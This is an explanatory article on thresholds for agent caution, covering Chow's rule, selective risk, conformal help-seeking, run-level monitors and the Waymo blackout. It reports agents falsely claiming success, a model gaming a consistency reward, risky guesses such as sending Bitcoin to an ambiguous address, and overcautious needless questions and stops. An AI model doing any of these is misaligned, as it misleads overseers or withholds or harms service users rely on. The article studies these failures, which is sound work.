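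In an even simpler failure, training on paraphrases can teach a model to give every question the same answer. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded only for consistency and learned to answer "Yes" to every question about an X-ray. It was almost perfectly consistent but no more accurate than chance. Adding a reward for right answers prevented this.

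Consistency training without known answers sometimes improves accuracy. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports that it raised accuracy on trivia questions from 51.5% to 61.0% in a system that looks up documents before answering. The paper acknowledges that some outputs became consistently wrong, but argues that this is better than being inconsistent and wrong. For an agent that treats instability as a warning, consistently wrong answers are worse, because a wrong answer that varies can still trigger the warning. After any such training, developers need to measure again how often stable answers are wrong, since the error rate at a given agreement score, such as 0.9, may have changed.

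## Choosing the threshold for caution

A warning score ranks judgments by how suspect they are, but an agent also needs a cut-off beyond which it stops acting on them. The right cut-off depends on how much harm an error would do and how much would be lost by acting cautiously.

### The break-even error rate

Suppose that a wrong action costs c, a right one costs nothing, and caution costs d whether or not the judgment was right. If the judgment is wrong with probability p, acting costs p·c on average. Acting is therefore cheaper than caution when

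p·c < d, or p < d/c

Under Chow's rule (1970), an agent should act only when p, the probability that acting is an error, is below the loss from asking a person divided by the loss from an error. If asking has a loss of 5 and an error has a loss of 100, the agent should act only when p is below 5/100, or 5%.

The limit varies with the action. If asking still carries a loss of 5, the limit is 50% for a mistake with a loss of 10 and 0.05% for one with a loss of 10,000. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the loss from caution can also vary from case to case. The agent only needs to know whether p is above or below the limit, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out.

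The simple version assumes that caution always prevents the error. If it prevents only a share r of errors, the expected loss with caution is d + (1 − r)·p·c, and the limit rises to d/(r·c). For example, a reviewer who catches half of the mistakes raises the limit from 5% to 10%. If the reviewer approves everything, r is zero and asking for review is never worthwhile.

### Turning an agreement score into an error rate

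Chow's rule requires a probability of error, which an agreement score does not provide. In Mehta's experiments, agreement and accuracy differed by an average of 9 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. An agent that treats an agreement score of 0.95 as a 5% risk of error could therefore misjudge the risk by a wide margin.

The remedy is to collect cases with known answers that were not used to design the score, group them by agreement score, and count the errors in each group. For example, Arana and colleagues found a 9.5% error rate for unanimous answers. An agent with that error rate and a 5% limit should not act even on full agreement. If the penalty for asking were 20 instead of 5, the limit would be 20%, and the agent could act only on full agreement.

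Error rates measured on small groups are unreliable. Being 95% confident that a group's error rate is below 5% requires at least 59 cases with no errors, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. With 100 cases, at most one error is acceptable. Much lower limits become impractical to check this way, since a limit of 0.05% would require about 6,000 cases with no errors.

### Risk and coverage

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that the downsides of a decision, such as disengaging a car's autopilot, are often too hard to quantify. They instead propose choosing an acceptable error rate and answering as many cases as possible without exceeding it.

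A risk-coverage curve shows the trade-off. It plots selective risk against coverage as the confidence threshold drops to admit held-out cases one at a time, from most to least confident. If the confidence score is useful, selective risk tends to rise as coverage grows.

Picking the threshold that looks best on this curve would be too optimistic, since its low error rate may be partly luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore calculate an upper bound b on the true error rate. If the system made e errors on the n held-out cases that passed the threshold, b is the solution of

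Σⱼ₌₀ᵉ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing e or fewer errors if the true rate were b. If the true rate were higher than b, that probability would be less than δ. The method searches for a threshold that has high coverage and a bound below the target. It divides δ among the thresholds it tries, so that trying many doesn't weaken the guarantee.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, with δ = 0.001. Without abstaining, the classifier was wrong on about 6.5% of images.

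| Target error rate | Error rate on new images | Images answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 84.7% |
| 3% | 2.6% | 89.7% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 96.0% |

On the harder ImageNet benchmark, the method answered almost 60% of the images and guaranteed with 99.9% probability that, when it answered, the right label would be among the classifier's top five at least 98% of the time. The confidence score was the highest probability the network assigned to any label. It didn't have to be calibrated, because the method used it only to rank cases.

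Such guarantees need a lot of data. With about 5,000 held-out images, the search tries 13 thresholds, and a 1% guarantee then requires at least 943 accepted images, even if the classifier gets all of them right.

A target for selective risk also permits some actions that Chow's rule forbids, because it limits only the average risk. Suppose an agent acts on 90 cases with a 1% risk of error and ten with a 40% risk. The average risk is 4.9%, which meets a 5% target. But with the costs above, acting on a risky case costs 400 on average, while asking about it costs 50. When the costs are known, applying the limit to each group of cases with similar scores is better than applying it to all cases together.

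### A robot that asks when several actions remain

Conformal prediction keeps a set of possible answers instead of accepting or rejecting one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to decide when a robot should ask a person for instructions. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps, labeled A to D. The system adds option E, "an option not listed here".
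2. The model chooses a letter, and the system records the probability it gives to each.
3. Before deployment, the researchers do this for N scenarios in which they know the right option. Each scenario's score is 1 minus the probability of the right option, so a high score means that the model gave it little support.
4. They sort the scores and take the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, counting from the lowest, where ε is the acceptable failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
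5. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
6. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

With 400 scenarios and ε = 0.15, q is the 341st lowest score. Suppose q is 0.8, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.2. Someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, both remain, and the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the model gives them 0.9 and 0.05, the robot picks up the plastic bowl without asking.

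The guarantee comes from ranking the new scenario's score among those of the other 400. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places. The right option stays in the set if the score is among the lowest 341, which has a probability of 341/401, or just over 85%. This figure is an average over possible calibration sets. Ren and colleagues chose a slightly stricter threshold so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of such sets.

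The argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate, but a worse model leads to more requests for help. On kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of trials. Without help, the plan was right 62% of the time. With GPT-3.5, which tended to favor the letters D and E regardless of which options they labeled, KnowNo also reached 87% but needed help in 86% of trials.

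The guarantee covers only the choice of plan. The robot completed just 76% of the kitchen tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly.

Meeting the target doesn't limit the error rate among actions the robot takes without asking. In the kitchen, the robot acted alone in 33% of trials, and the plan was wrong in 13% of all trials. If all the failures had occurred when it acted alone, 39% of its unassisted choices would have been wrong, and the system would still have met its target. An agent that needs to limit such errors should control selective risk instead.

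### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Formally, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Changing the agent's settings is enough to violate this assumption.

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the models and questions the same and changed only the temperature and the precision of the models' stored weights. The prediction sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. Across eight small models on a multiple-choice benchmark, they did so 90.2% of the time on average when calibration and deployment used the same settings. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst case was 50.8%. In other tests, the same kind of mismatch did little harm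 or made the sets contain the right answer more often than intended, so the damage is hard to predict.

The temperature formula shows how this happens. Suppose a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.6, the right one 0.3 and a third one 0.1 at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. With a cut-off of 0.25, the agent would ask at T = 1 because two options pass, but at T = 0.5 only the wrong option passes, so the agent takes it without asking. Agreement scores have the same weakness. Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating separately for every setting that might be used and then applying the most cautious threshold, which produces larger sets and therefore more questions.

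Changes in the task are harder to prepare for. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested small language models on new topics, new mixes of right answers and altered lists of options. They aimed for an error rate of at most 10% among answered cases and chose thresholds with a bound like Geifman and El-Yaniv's, at 90% confidence. With a score trained on several warning signs, the error rate exceeded the target in three to five of 27 tests. With the model's highest probability as the score, it exceeded the target in five to 15 tests, and conformal sets failed in nine to 14. Valid 90% guarantees would have failed in about three tests at most, so the trained score came close. But that score and its threshold drew on examples from two other changes in the task, and Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for changes nobody has seen.

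Some methods offer guarantees that hold under limited change. The guarantee in *When Environments Shift* (2026) covers any new distribution within a chosen distance of the old one. The designer must choose that distance in advance, and a larger distance makes the system more cautious everywhere. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in how operators behave can gradually invalidate a robot's thresholds.

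An agent can at least watch for signs of change. Saeed and colleagues compared how often each answer appeared in the last 50 decisions with how often it had appeared before. This comparison caught 95% to 99% of changes in the mix of right answers, which confidence-based monitors missed. After an alarm, their system switches to a stricter threshold until it has new labeled cases.

### Why most warnings can be false

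When errors are rare, even a fairly good detector gives mostly false warnings. Suppose 5% of an agent's judgments are wrong, and a detector flags 60% of the wrong judgments and 20% of the right ones. Among 1,000 judgments, it flags 30 of the 50 wrong ones and 190 of the 950 right ones, so only 30 of its 220 warnings, or 14%, are correct.

In terms of odds, the calculation is

odds of error after a warning = odds of error before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

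Here the odds of an error start at 5 to 95. A warning multiplies them by 3, the 60% detection rate divided by the 20% false-alarm rate, giving 15 to 95, so about 14% of warnings are correct. Reducing false alarms usually helps more than catching more errors. A perfect detection rate would raise the share of correct warnings only to 21%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5% would raise it to 39%.

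In *HALLMARK* (2026), language models check the citations in scientific papers. If 2% of citations are faulty, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a detector looks for agents that report success on a task they have failed. When it flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of these false reports, but half of the flagged runs were false alarms. The paper recommends using the detector to choose which runs a person should review, rather than letting it act by itself.

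A warning can be worth heeding even if it is usually false. With a limit of 5%, a 14% risk of error justifies caution. The 780 judgments without a warning include 20 errors, a rate of 2.6%, so the agent should act on those. Per 1,000 judgments, always acting would cause a loss of 50 × 100 = 5,000, and always being cautious would cause the same loss, 1,000 × 5. Following the detector reduces the loss to 3,100, which is 20 × 100 for the missed errors plus 220 × 5 for the warnings. If each use of caution caused a loss of 20 instead of 5, the limit would be 20%, and the agent would do better to ignore the warnings. These totals assume that caution works, but a person who receives seven warnings for every real error may start approving them unread.

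### Thresholds for a whole run

An agent that checks itself at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each of 50 independent steps has a 2% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. Keeping that chance at 5% for the whole run would require a rate of about 0.1% per step.

Steps are rarely independent, so the true figure may be much lower than 64%, and could be as low as 2% if the false alarms all fell in the same few runs. Measuring false alarms over whole runs is therefore better than calculating them from single steps. A simple procedure is to record the highest warning score in each of many successful runs and set the threshold so that only 5% of these maximums, for example, exceed it. A new successful run then has about a 5% chance of triggering any alarm, regardless of how its steps depend on one another. STAC sets its threshold in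 the same way.

Römer and colleagues compared the two approaches in robot experiments. FIPER's looser threshold, set separately for each time step, caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs. A single threshold based on each run's maximum score caught 59% of failures and flagged 13% of successful runs.

KnowNo extends its guarantee to tasks with several steps by scoring each calibration run by the lowest probability the model gave the right option at any step. When a robot arm sorted food with a target of 75%, it planned correctly in 76% of trials. It asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. *CoFineLLM* (2025) and *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) also calibrate on whole sequences.

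The weakness of a maximum is that one odd step in an otherwise good run can push the threshold up. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, instead compare how likely the whole sequence of scores so far would be in a failed run and in a successful one. They set the threshold on the highest value that this ratio reaches in successful runs. On HotpotQA questions, with an allowed false-alarm rate of 40%, the results were:

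| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, same cut-off at every step | 60% | 84% |
| Raw score, whole-run threshold | 12% | 36% |
| Likelihood ratio, whole-run threshold | 31% | 78% |

The ratio recovered most of the detections lost with the whole-run threshold, while staying within the limit. Estimating the ratio takes a few hundred labeled runs.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, found that a single threshold on the raw score for the whole run was often competitive with this method. On mathematics problems, the ratio caught more wrong answers, but the simple threshold raised its alarms earlier, after about half of the solution. Sadhuka and colleagues had instead found that the ratio stopped failed runs sooner. The results may differ partly because Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over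 the failures that a method caught, which makes a method look slower if it also catches some difficult failures late.

The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. With about 30% of correct solutions flagged, a separate model trained to check each step caught over 90% of the wrong ones, while the solving model's own token probabilities caught only around half.

### When the agent keeps switching

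The decision to be cautious is itself a judgment, and it can be unstable too. Suppose an agent draws ten samples at each check and acts normally if at least eight agree. If the true share of the most common answer is 0.8, eight or more agree 68% of the time. The agent would then switch modes between successive checks with probability 2 × 0.68 × 0.32, or 44%, even though the true share stayed the same.

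Caution can also cause switching by changing what the agent observes. A robot that slows down gets sharper camera images, so its judgments become steadier and it speeds up again. The images then blur, and the cycle repeats. Measuring instability more accurately would not stop this, because the score is right each time.

Frequent switching is costly when a person has to take over. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the burden on the person as

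B = L·C + D

where C is the number of switches, L is the time each one takes, and D is the time that the person spends in control. Taking over ten times for two actions each costs 20L + 20, while taking over twice for ten actions each costs only 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the totals are 120 and 40.

Switching can also be a problem when processing paperwork. *Stable Decision Routing in Agentic Financial AI via Self-Reported Uncertainty Signals* altered 300 synthetic credit applications and counted how often the decision to send a case to a human reviewer changed. Routing cases by a language model's stated uncertainty produced 69% fewer changes than simple heuristics that sent a similar share of cases to review. A stable rule may still send the wrong cases to review, which the study did not aim to test.

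### Hysteresis

The standard remedy for frequent switching in control engineering is hysteresis, using one threshold to enter caution and a stricter one to leave it. In the example with ten samples, the agent might become cautious when six or fewer agree and return to normal only when nine or more do. If the true share is 0.8, it would switch between the two modes at 18% of checks instead of 44%.

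This makes the agent slower to react. If the true share drops to 0.6, the agent takes an average of 1.6 checks to become cautious, compared with 1.2 under the single threshold. The designer can avoid this delay by keeping the original entry threshold and raising the exit threshold to nine. But the agent then switches at 35% of checks, which removes most of the benefit.

In LazyDAgger, a robot hands over control when a classifier predicts that the robot's action would differ from a person's by more than a set threshold. Once the person is in control, the robot can compare its proposed action with what the person actually does instead of relying on the prediction. It takes control back only when the difference is below a second, lower threshold. On three simulated tasks, LazyDAgger reduced switches of control by an average of 60% compared with a similar method that used a single threshold.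 It also added noise to the person's actions during training to show the robot more situations, so the second threshold may not account for the whole reduction.

### Holding times and persistence filters

A minimum holding time keeps the agent cautious for a fixed period after each alarm. This limits the number of switches however much the score fluctuates, but it also prolongs the caution after a false alarm. Suppose a robot checks itself ten times a second, has a 2% false-alarm rate per check, and stays cautious for five seconds after each alarm. Once it returns to normal operation, it will go an average of 50 checks, or five seconds, before the next false alarm, so it will spend half its time needlessly cautious. A minimum holding time for normal operation would be worse, because it would stop the robot from reacting to danger during that period.

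A persistence filter reduces false alarms by requiring k warnings in a row. If false warnings are independent and each has probability f, the probability of k in a row is fᵏ. With f = 2% and k = 2, the robot would average 255 seconds between false alarms and, with the same holding time, would spend only about 2% of its time holding.

The filter adds a delay of at least k − 1 checks. The delay is longer if the detector sometimes misses the problem, because each miss restarts the count. If it gives a warning with probability s at each check while something is wrong, the average number of checks until an alarm is

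(1 − sᵏ) / ((1 − s) · sᵏ)

The table uses a detection rate of 60% per check, a false-alarm rate of 2%, and a car that travels at 20 meters per second and checks itself ten times a second.

| Warnings required in a row | Chance of a false alarm in 50 checks | Average checks until a real problem triggers the alarm | Distance traveled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 1.7 | 3 m |
| 2 | 1.9% | 4.4 | 9 m |
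| 3 | 0.04% | 9.1 | 18 m |

Requiring a second warning removes nearly all the false alarms and adds about six meters. Requiring a third adds another nine meters and removes few additional false alarms. In real systems, these requirements probably remove fewer false alarms, because false warnings tend to come in groups. They probably also add less distance, because real problems tend to cause unbroken runs of warnings.

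A filter that requires consecutive warnings can also miss flicker. If a judgment looks suspect in every other frame, there are never two warnings in a row. Requiring three warnings in the last five frames would catch this pattern.

Smoothing the score before applying the threshold has a similar effect. The robot monitor in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* averages the last 50 scores, giving the most weight to the newest. If the weights fall linearly with age, a score that jumps from zero to one takes 15 samples to push the average above 0.5, compared with 26 if the weights are equal. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) describes the same trade-off between reacting quickly and filtering out noise. It compares the switches its filter would have made with those human operators chose to make, and penalizes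 any that do not match.

The acceptable delay depends on what can go wrong while the agent waits. A robot sorting toys can wait for a third warning, but an agent about to send a payment cannot, because the money would be gone before the next check. Römer and colleagues suggest a more sensitive alarm where failures could endanger people or damage expensive objects. With a whole-run threshold, letting either of their two warning signs trigger the alarm, instead of requiring both, raised the share of failures caught from 59% to 93% and moved the average warning from 45% to 20% of the time limit. It also raised the share of successful runs flagged from 13% to 57%. If one run in ten fails, the sensitive alarm catches 34 more failures per 1,000 runs and raises 396 more false alarms. By the reasoning behind Chow's rule, that is worthwhile if a failure is more than about 13 times as bad as having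 to respond to an alarm.

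## What an agent can do when its judgment is unstable

When a judgment fails the threshold, the right response depends on which interpretations of the agent's situation or instruction could still be correct.

| Response | When it fits | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | A lookup, a closer view or a short wait could settle the doubt | The situation gets worse in the meantime |
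| Ask the user | Only the user knows the answer | Nobody replies |
| Pass the step to a stronger model | The request is clear but the step is hard | The stronger model makes the same mistake |
| Take a reversible step | Undoing a mistake costs less than preventing it | Nobody notices the mistake in time |
| Take an action that suits every live interpretation | Such an action exists | The agent has overlooked the right interpretation |
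| Withdraw from the task | Every option is risky, and leaving the task undone is safe | The task was urgent |
| Stop at once | Continuing could cause immediate harm | The agent is blocking someone's way |

Most research on these responses triggers them with signals other than flips in a model's judgment, such as token probabilities or doubt expressed in the model's output. This research therefore provides more evidence about how useful the responses are than about whether a flip is a good trigger for them.

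### Act, ask or relax

Often the agent can act anyway, because the uncertainty doesn't change what it should do. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin et al., 2026) turns this into a rule. Let Γ(i) be the set of actions acceptable if interpretation i is right.

1. If some action belongs to Γ(i) for every live interpretation, take it.
2. If every Γ(i) contains at least one action but no action belongs to all of them, ask the question that decides between them.
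3. If no action meets the requirements, propose the cheapest permitted change to them, together with an action that this change makes possible.

Suppose a store's customer-service agent reads the message "My lamp arrived broken, please sort this out." In ten samples, the agent classifies it as a refund request five times, a replacement request three times and a repair request twice. The agreement score is 0.5 and the answer entropy is 1.03, so most thresholds would trigger caution. But if the store needs the broken lamp back in all three cases, the agent can send a prepaid return label immediately, because that step is right whichever classification is correct.

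Once the lamp is back, the three interpretations call for different actions, so the agent should ask what the customer wants. If the customer wants a replacement and the lamp is out of stock, more questions about their wishes can't help. The agent should then propose a change, such as the same lamp in another color.

If the agent had grouped the ten samples by the next action instead of by label, their entropy would have been zero and would not have triggered caution.

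Choosing an action that suits every interpretation depends on having a complete list of interpretations. Repeated sampling can supply a list, but Nahum and colleagues showed that a model that identifies only one interpretation may give the same answer every time. The agent would then mistake an action that suits only that interpretation for one that suits them all.

The rule also depends on what counts as acceptable. Suppose one apartment is best if the user cares most about quiet, another is best if they care most about space, and a third is a close second either way. The agent can choose the third if a close second is acceptable, but if only the best is, it has to ask the user which matters more.

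Finally, the rule doesn't account for probabilities, so even a very unlikely interpretation can require the agent to ask a question. A sensible refinement would be to drop an interpretation when the expected loss from ignoring it is smaller than the loss from asking, which is the reasoning behind Chow's rule.

### How well models apply the rule

Li, Lin and colleagues tested the rule on 4,320 problems about choosing apartments, scheduling meetings, allocating objects and matching people in pairs. Each problem had a counterpart with the same source of uncertainty, such as a missing preference. The model should act in one and ask or propose a change in the other. The problems listed the possible interpretations, so the test involved no flips and did not measure whether models can list them on their own.

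Both models with a detailed error breakdown mostly erred by intervening when they should have acted. GPT-6 Astra was wrong on 303 of the 2,160 problems where it should have acted (14%), but on only 18 of the 2,160 where it should have intervened (0.8%). For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 468 (22%) and 83 (4%).

The instructions made a large difference. On half of the problems, the researchers compared the original instructions with two other versions. One spelled out the form of the answer, and the other did the same but also asked for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference.

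| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decision, original instructions | 92.6% | 85.7% | 92.1% |
| Right decision, form of answer spelled out | 94.6% | 90.6% | 95.8% |
| Right decision, evidence required too | 97.6% | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| Both problems of a pair right, original instructions | 85.7% | 74.1% | 84.4% |
| Both problems of a pair right, evidence required too | 95.2% | 88.7% | 94.0% |

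Requiring evidence probably helps because a model that writes down the best action under each possibility can check whether those actions are the same. An agent's designer could add this requirement to its instructions. Giving the models four ready-made answers to choose from was less reliable. It helped GPT-6 Astra and Gemini but lowered Claude's share of right decisions from 90.6% to 83.4%.

A correct decision also doesn't help unless the agent produces a usable question or action. With the original instructions, 50.8% of GPT-6 Astra's responses passed a check of their full content, compared with 94.4% when the instructions spelled out the form of the response. Much of that gap arose because the original instructions didn't specify where to put the action. In a follow-up on 540 problems that required intervention, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.1% after receiving a reply to its question or proposal.

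### Steps that the agent can undo

A reversible step can be cheaper than a question. Let p be the chance that the step is wrong, u the cost of undoing it, c the cost of a mistake that nobody notices in time, and r the chance that somebody does notice. Acting then has an expected cost of

p · (r·u + (1 − r)·c)

Suppose p is 0.3, u is 2, c is 100 and the loss from asking a question is 5. If somebody would notice 99% of mistakes, the expected loss from acting is 0.3 × (1.98 + 1) ≈ 0.9, so the agent should act despite a 30% chance of being wrong. If somebody would notice only 80%, the expected loss from acting is 0.3 × (1.6 + 20) ≈ 6.5, so the agent should ask. Acting and asking are equally good when somebody would notice about 85% of mistakes.

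When an agent is in doubt, moving files to an archive folder instead of deleting them is a good response only if someone will look for a missing file before the archive is emptied. The agent can make this more likely by telling the user what it did and how to reverse it, which takes less of the user's time than a question because the user doesn't have to reply.

Gathering information is worthwhile under similar conditions. The information must be able to change the action, and the delay must not do more harm than the information does good. A car traveling at 20 meters per second gets a closer view of an object ahead if it waits a second before braking, but it loses 20 meters of stopping distance. Slowing down right away gives it a better view and leaves more room to stop.

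### Passing a hard step to a stronger model

Questions to the user don't help if the request is clear and the agent just finds the next step difficult. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, pass such steps to a larger model:

1. A small, cheap model reasons about the situation and picks an action.
2. The system calculates the average negative log-probability of the action's tokens, which is high when the model gave them low probabilities.
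3. If this score exceeds a threshold, a larger model reasons from scratch and picks the action instead.

The researchers set the threshold on 100 practice runs, aiming for five calls to the larger model per task. They then tested the system on 400 simulated household tasks and 200 grid puzzles in which the agent has to find a key and open a door. These are the results for Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one:

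| System | Household tasks solved | Cost of the household tasks | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | $9 | 85.5% |
| Large model takes random steps | 77.0% | $14 | 93.0% |
| Large model takes uncertain steps | 80.8% | $16 | 95.0% |
| Large model alone | 78.3% | $45 | 99.0% |

On the household tasks, the combination matched the large model on its own at about a third of the cost, using the large model for about 15% of the steps. On the puzzles, the combination scored four points lower than the large model on its own.

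Most of the improvement came from using a better model for some steps rather than from choosing which steps to hand over. Random handovers achieved 8.7 of the 12.5 points gained on household tasks and 7.5 of the 9.5 on puzzles. Piatrashyn and colleagues found that handing over uncertain steps beat random handovers with every pair of models they tried, but the differences in the table are within the margin of error.

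The difference may be small partly because the handovers often came late. On the household tasks, they clustered toward the end of long runs, when the small model had already taken many poor steps.

ReDAct uses token probabilities, not flips, to trigger a handover. The researchers compared the two kinds of signal on 2,411 steps that GPT-5.2 had labeled as good or bad. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between samples, predicted bad steps with an AUROC of 0.665. The average entropy of the token probabilities scored 0.710 and needed only one sample, so an agent with access to these probabilities has little reason to resample before each handover.

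### Withdrawing from a task

A risky or incomplete request stays that way when an agent hands it to a larger model, so the agent can withdraw instead. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this in ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, door locks and medical records. Its 144 scenarios contain harmless requests that leave out something important.

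The researchers compared three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting, the second allowed the agent to quit at any time, and the third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. The third also prohibited quitting if the agent could learn more through safe actions or had another option that was definitely safe.

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the first set of instructions, the agent sent the money to the first address. With the second set, it noticed the ambiguity and sent the money anyway. With the third set, it stopped and asked which address to use.

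Another language model graded each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Across 12 models, the option to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. The explicit duty to quit raised it by 0.39 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

| Model | Safety before | Safety with the duty to quit | Change in helpfulness | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.02 | 2.23 | −0.01 | 72% |
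| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 | 2.13 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.43 | +0.03 | 1% |

The small loss of helpfulness is less impressive than it seems, because the grading instructions awarded 3 points for safety and 2 for helpfulness to an agent that quit a risky, ambiguous task to ask for clarification. An agent that quit every scenario immediately could therefore have received those scores if the grader had judged every scenario risky and ambiguous. No model scored as high as 2 for helpfulness, whatever instructions it was given.

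The scenarios were also incomplete by design, so models had few chances to quit needlessly. The study provides good evidence that many models act on risky guesses unless their instructions forbid it, but much less evidence about how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon ordinary work.

Bonagiri and colleagues let each model decide when to quit based on its own assessment of the situation. They ran every agent at temperature zero, so flips did not affect that decision. A designer could add a flip in the proposed action as another condition for quitting.

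### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the model report two numbers at every step to help the agent tell an incomplete request from a hard step. The first is its uncertainty about the request, from 0 if there is only one correct reading to 1 if critical details are missing. The second is its confidence that the chosen action will make progress. If the first number is at least 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification. The model includes both numbers in its ordinary output, so repeated sampling is unnecessary.

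Matsnev tested this on online shopping and household tasks after removing details, such as the color of a shirt or the place to put a mug, from half of the requests. If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version. On the household tasks, using the two numbers instead of a single confidence score raised the F1 score for asking, which combines precision and recall, by 73%, averaged across five models.

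Individual models behaved very differently:

| Model and tasks | Questions that were needed | Incomplete requests that led to a question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, household | 94% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, household | 59% | 93% |
| GLM-4.7, shopping | 69% | 83% |
| GPT-5.1, shopping | 27% | 11% |

Half of the requests in the shopping tasks were incomplete, but only 27% of GPT-5.1's questions were about those requests, which is worse than asking at random. Shoppers often leave details open, and a model may have trouble telling whether a shopper forgot to state a preference or has none.

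Reporting two numbers instead of a single confidence score also seems to have distracted the models slightly. Average success across all five models and five benchmarks, including three without altered requests, fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. Matsnev found that in some failed runs, much of the reasoning was about whether the request was complete and little was about the action.

### The cost of needless questions

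Needless questions would be more common in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of requests are likely to lack something important. On the household tasks, DeepSeek's figures imply that it asked about roughly 64% of the complete requests, while GPT-5.1 asked about roughly 3%. If only 10% of requests were incomplete and these rates stayed the same, 1,000 requests would produce the following questions:

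| Model | Needed questions | Needless questions | Incomplete requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93 | 579 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48 | 29 | 52 |

DeepSeek would catch 45 more incomplete requests but ask 550 more needless questions, or about 12 for each request caught. If each question takes the user one minute, catching an incomplete request takes about 13 minutes, including the question that was needed. That is worthwhile only when acting on the incomplete request would be worse for the user than losing those 13 minutes. It probably wouldn't be if the agent buys shirts with free returns, but it would be if the agent transfers money.

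The act, ask or relax rule could remove some of these questions. Matsnev's agent asks whenever the request seems incomplete, even if every way of completing it would lead to the same next step. An agent told to "put a mug somewhere" has to find a mug first, so it could postpone its question until it is holding one. However, the user may have left by then, which would make it harder to get an answer.

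### The San Francisco blackout

For one agent with one user, it is reasonable to assume that each question imposes the same burden. That assumption fails when many agents share the same helpers, as it did during a power outage in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. A car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. The worker sends the car advice but doesn't steer it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted a few days later.

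Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a filing to California regulators. The first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and replies slowed. The cars were designed to wait for a reply, so some stood still at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

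Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, and the car drove on by itself after over 96% of them. Some of the stops had causes other than dark signals, such as heavy traffic. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four crossings.

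Those stops still did harm. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

Each car's request may have been reasonable by itself. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". Waymo writes that it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

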